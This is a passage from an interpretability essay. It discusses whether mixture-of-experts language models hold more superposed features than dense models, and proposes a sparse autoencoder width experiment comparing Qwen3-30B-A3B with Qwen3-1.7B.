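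Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied the same question in toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. Their networks passed 100 features through 20 dimensions. The dense model used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the MoE models divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model represented more features than it had dimensions, but the MoE models represented only about one feature per dimension, and superposition fell as the number of experts rose. The dense model also had lower error, though the gap shrank with more experts.

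One reason is that features in different experts of the toy model can't interfere with each other. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense model represented ten features that could all interfere with one another. An MoE model with three two-dimensional experts represented eight features, each of which could interfere only with others in the same expert.

This example holds the total number of dimensions constant, so it doesn't directly address *Qwen-Scope*'s choice. A dense model with as many active dimensions as the MoE model would have only two, leaving much less room for eight features. An MoE model may represent fewer features than a dense model of equal total size but more than one of equal active size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has far more total parameters than Qwen3-1.7B and somewhat more active ones, so the toy result doesn't show which of the two has more features.

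### What happens when the experts' outputs add up

Less superposition inside the experts doesn't imply less in an SAE's input vector. The toy experts each have their own hidden space, and the neurons that Herbst and colleagues tested are also inside the experts. In a language model, the outputs of all experts share the same d dimensions. Experts with less superposition could even increase superposition in the summed output, if each of their many neurons writes a different feature.

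Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and MoE language models for *Mixture of Wide Experts*, all with 19 layers, a hidden size of 768 and almost the same computation per token. Each dense layer's feed-forward network has 455 neurons, while each MoE layer has 768 experts with eight neurons each, or 6,144 neurons in total, of which 304 are active on any token. If every neuron represented one feature, the MoE layer could write 13.5 times as many features as the dense layer to its 768 output dimensions. Real neurons don't match features this neatly, but the calculation shows how experts could have less superposition than dense networks while the layer's output has more.

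Mankash and colleagues also measured how easily single entries of a layer's output can be interpreted. A language model described what each entry responds to from 20 passages, then scored how well the description fitted 20 others. They corrected the score r with q, the score of a description borrowed from another entry:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

The average specificity was 0.268 for the MoE model and 0.375 for the dense one, so the MoE model's output was harder to interpret. This is consistent with the summed output containing more features, but specificity doesn't measure how many there are. Rotating the activation space would also make individual entries harder to interpret without adding features, and an SAE could learn the rotated directions just as well. The MoE model also predicted text better, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.45, so it had evidently learned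 something the dense model hadn't, though the improvement may not have come from additional features.

Their own design, the Mixture of Wide Experts, removes the overlap. Each expert reads the whole activation vector but writes to only one output entry, which no other expert in that layer can change. The entries had a specificity of 0.523. They also trained TopK SAEs (12,288 latents, expansion factor 16, k = 38) on the layer outputs of the dense model and the new design. The latents scored 0.489 for the dense model and 0.556 for the new design.

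The comparison is well controlled because both models had the same hidden size, training text, dictionary width, k and type of activation. At the ordinary expansion factor, the model with routed experts had latents at least as interpretable as those of the dense model. But this model's new design avoids the overlap that might make a standard MoE model need more latents, so the result may not hold for standard MoE models. Repeating the comparison with a standard MoE model and several dictionary widths would be more informative.

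### A test that varies only the width

None of the experiments described here varies width alone on dense and MoE models that match in other respects. A suitable test would start with three models that have the same hidden size, number of layers and training text:

- an MoE model
- a small dense model with as many parameters as the MoE model uses per token
- a large dense model with as many parameters as the MoE model has in total, which requires a much wider feed-forward network in each layer

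Researchers would then train SAEs at the same layer of each model, with expansion factors of 16, 64 and perhaps 256. Every SAE should have the same k and be trained to convergence, since training on a fixed number of tokens puts wider dictionaries at a disadvantage. Repeating the experiment with another k would show whether the result depends on k. Training on both the layer's output and the residual stream would show whether any difference remains after the rest of the model's activations are added.

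Since some models are harder to reconstruct than others, the useful comparison is how much of the error a wider dictionary removes:

$$G = \frac{E(32{,}768) - E(131{,}072)}{E(32{,}768)}$$

where E(n) is the normalised error at width n. The GPT-4 law gives a G of 13% at k = 50 and 14% at k = 100. If G were clearly higher for the MoE model than for the small dense model, quadrupling the width would benefit the MoE model more. The large dense model would help to explain why. A similar G there would suggest that total parameters matter, however the model uses them, while a lower one would point to something about routing.

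Reconstruction error alone can't show whether the extra latents represent new features. Inserting latents from the wider dictionary into the narrower one, as Bussmann and Leask did, would help distinguish latents that carry new information from finer versions of existing ones. The researchers would need several random seeds, because TopK dictionaries of equal width differ considerably from seed to seed. They could also check whether the wider dictionary gains latents for a fixed list of rare concepts, and whether absorption gets worse by the same amount in all three models.

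A test that takes less compute could use existing models and only four new SAEs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, *Qwen-Scope* already has dictionaries with 32,768 latents at k = 50 and 131,072 latents at k = 100. Training the two missing combinations at one layer would separate the effects of width and k. Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model with the same hidden size, already has dictionaries with 32,768 latents at both values of k, so training two more with 131,072 latents would complete the comparison. The two models also differ in depth and active parameters, so a difference in G would still have several possible causes. If there were no difference, the case for giving this MoE model a larger expansion factor than a dense one would be much weaker.
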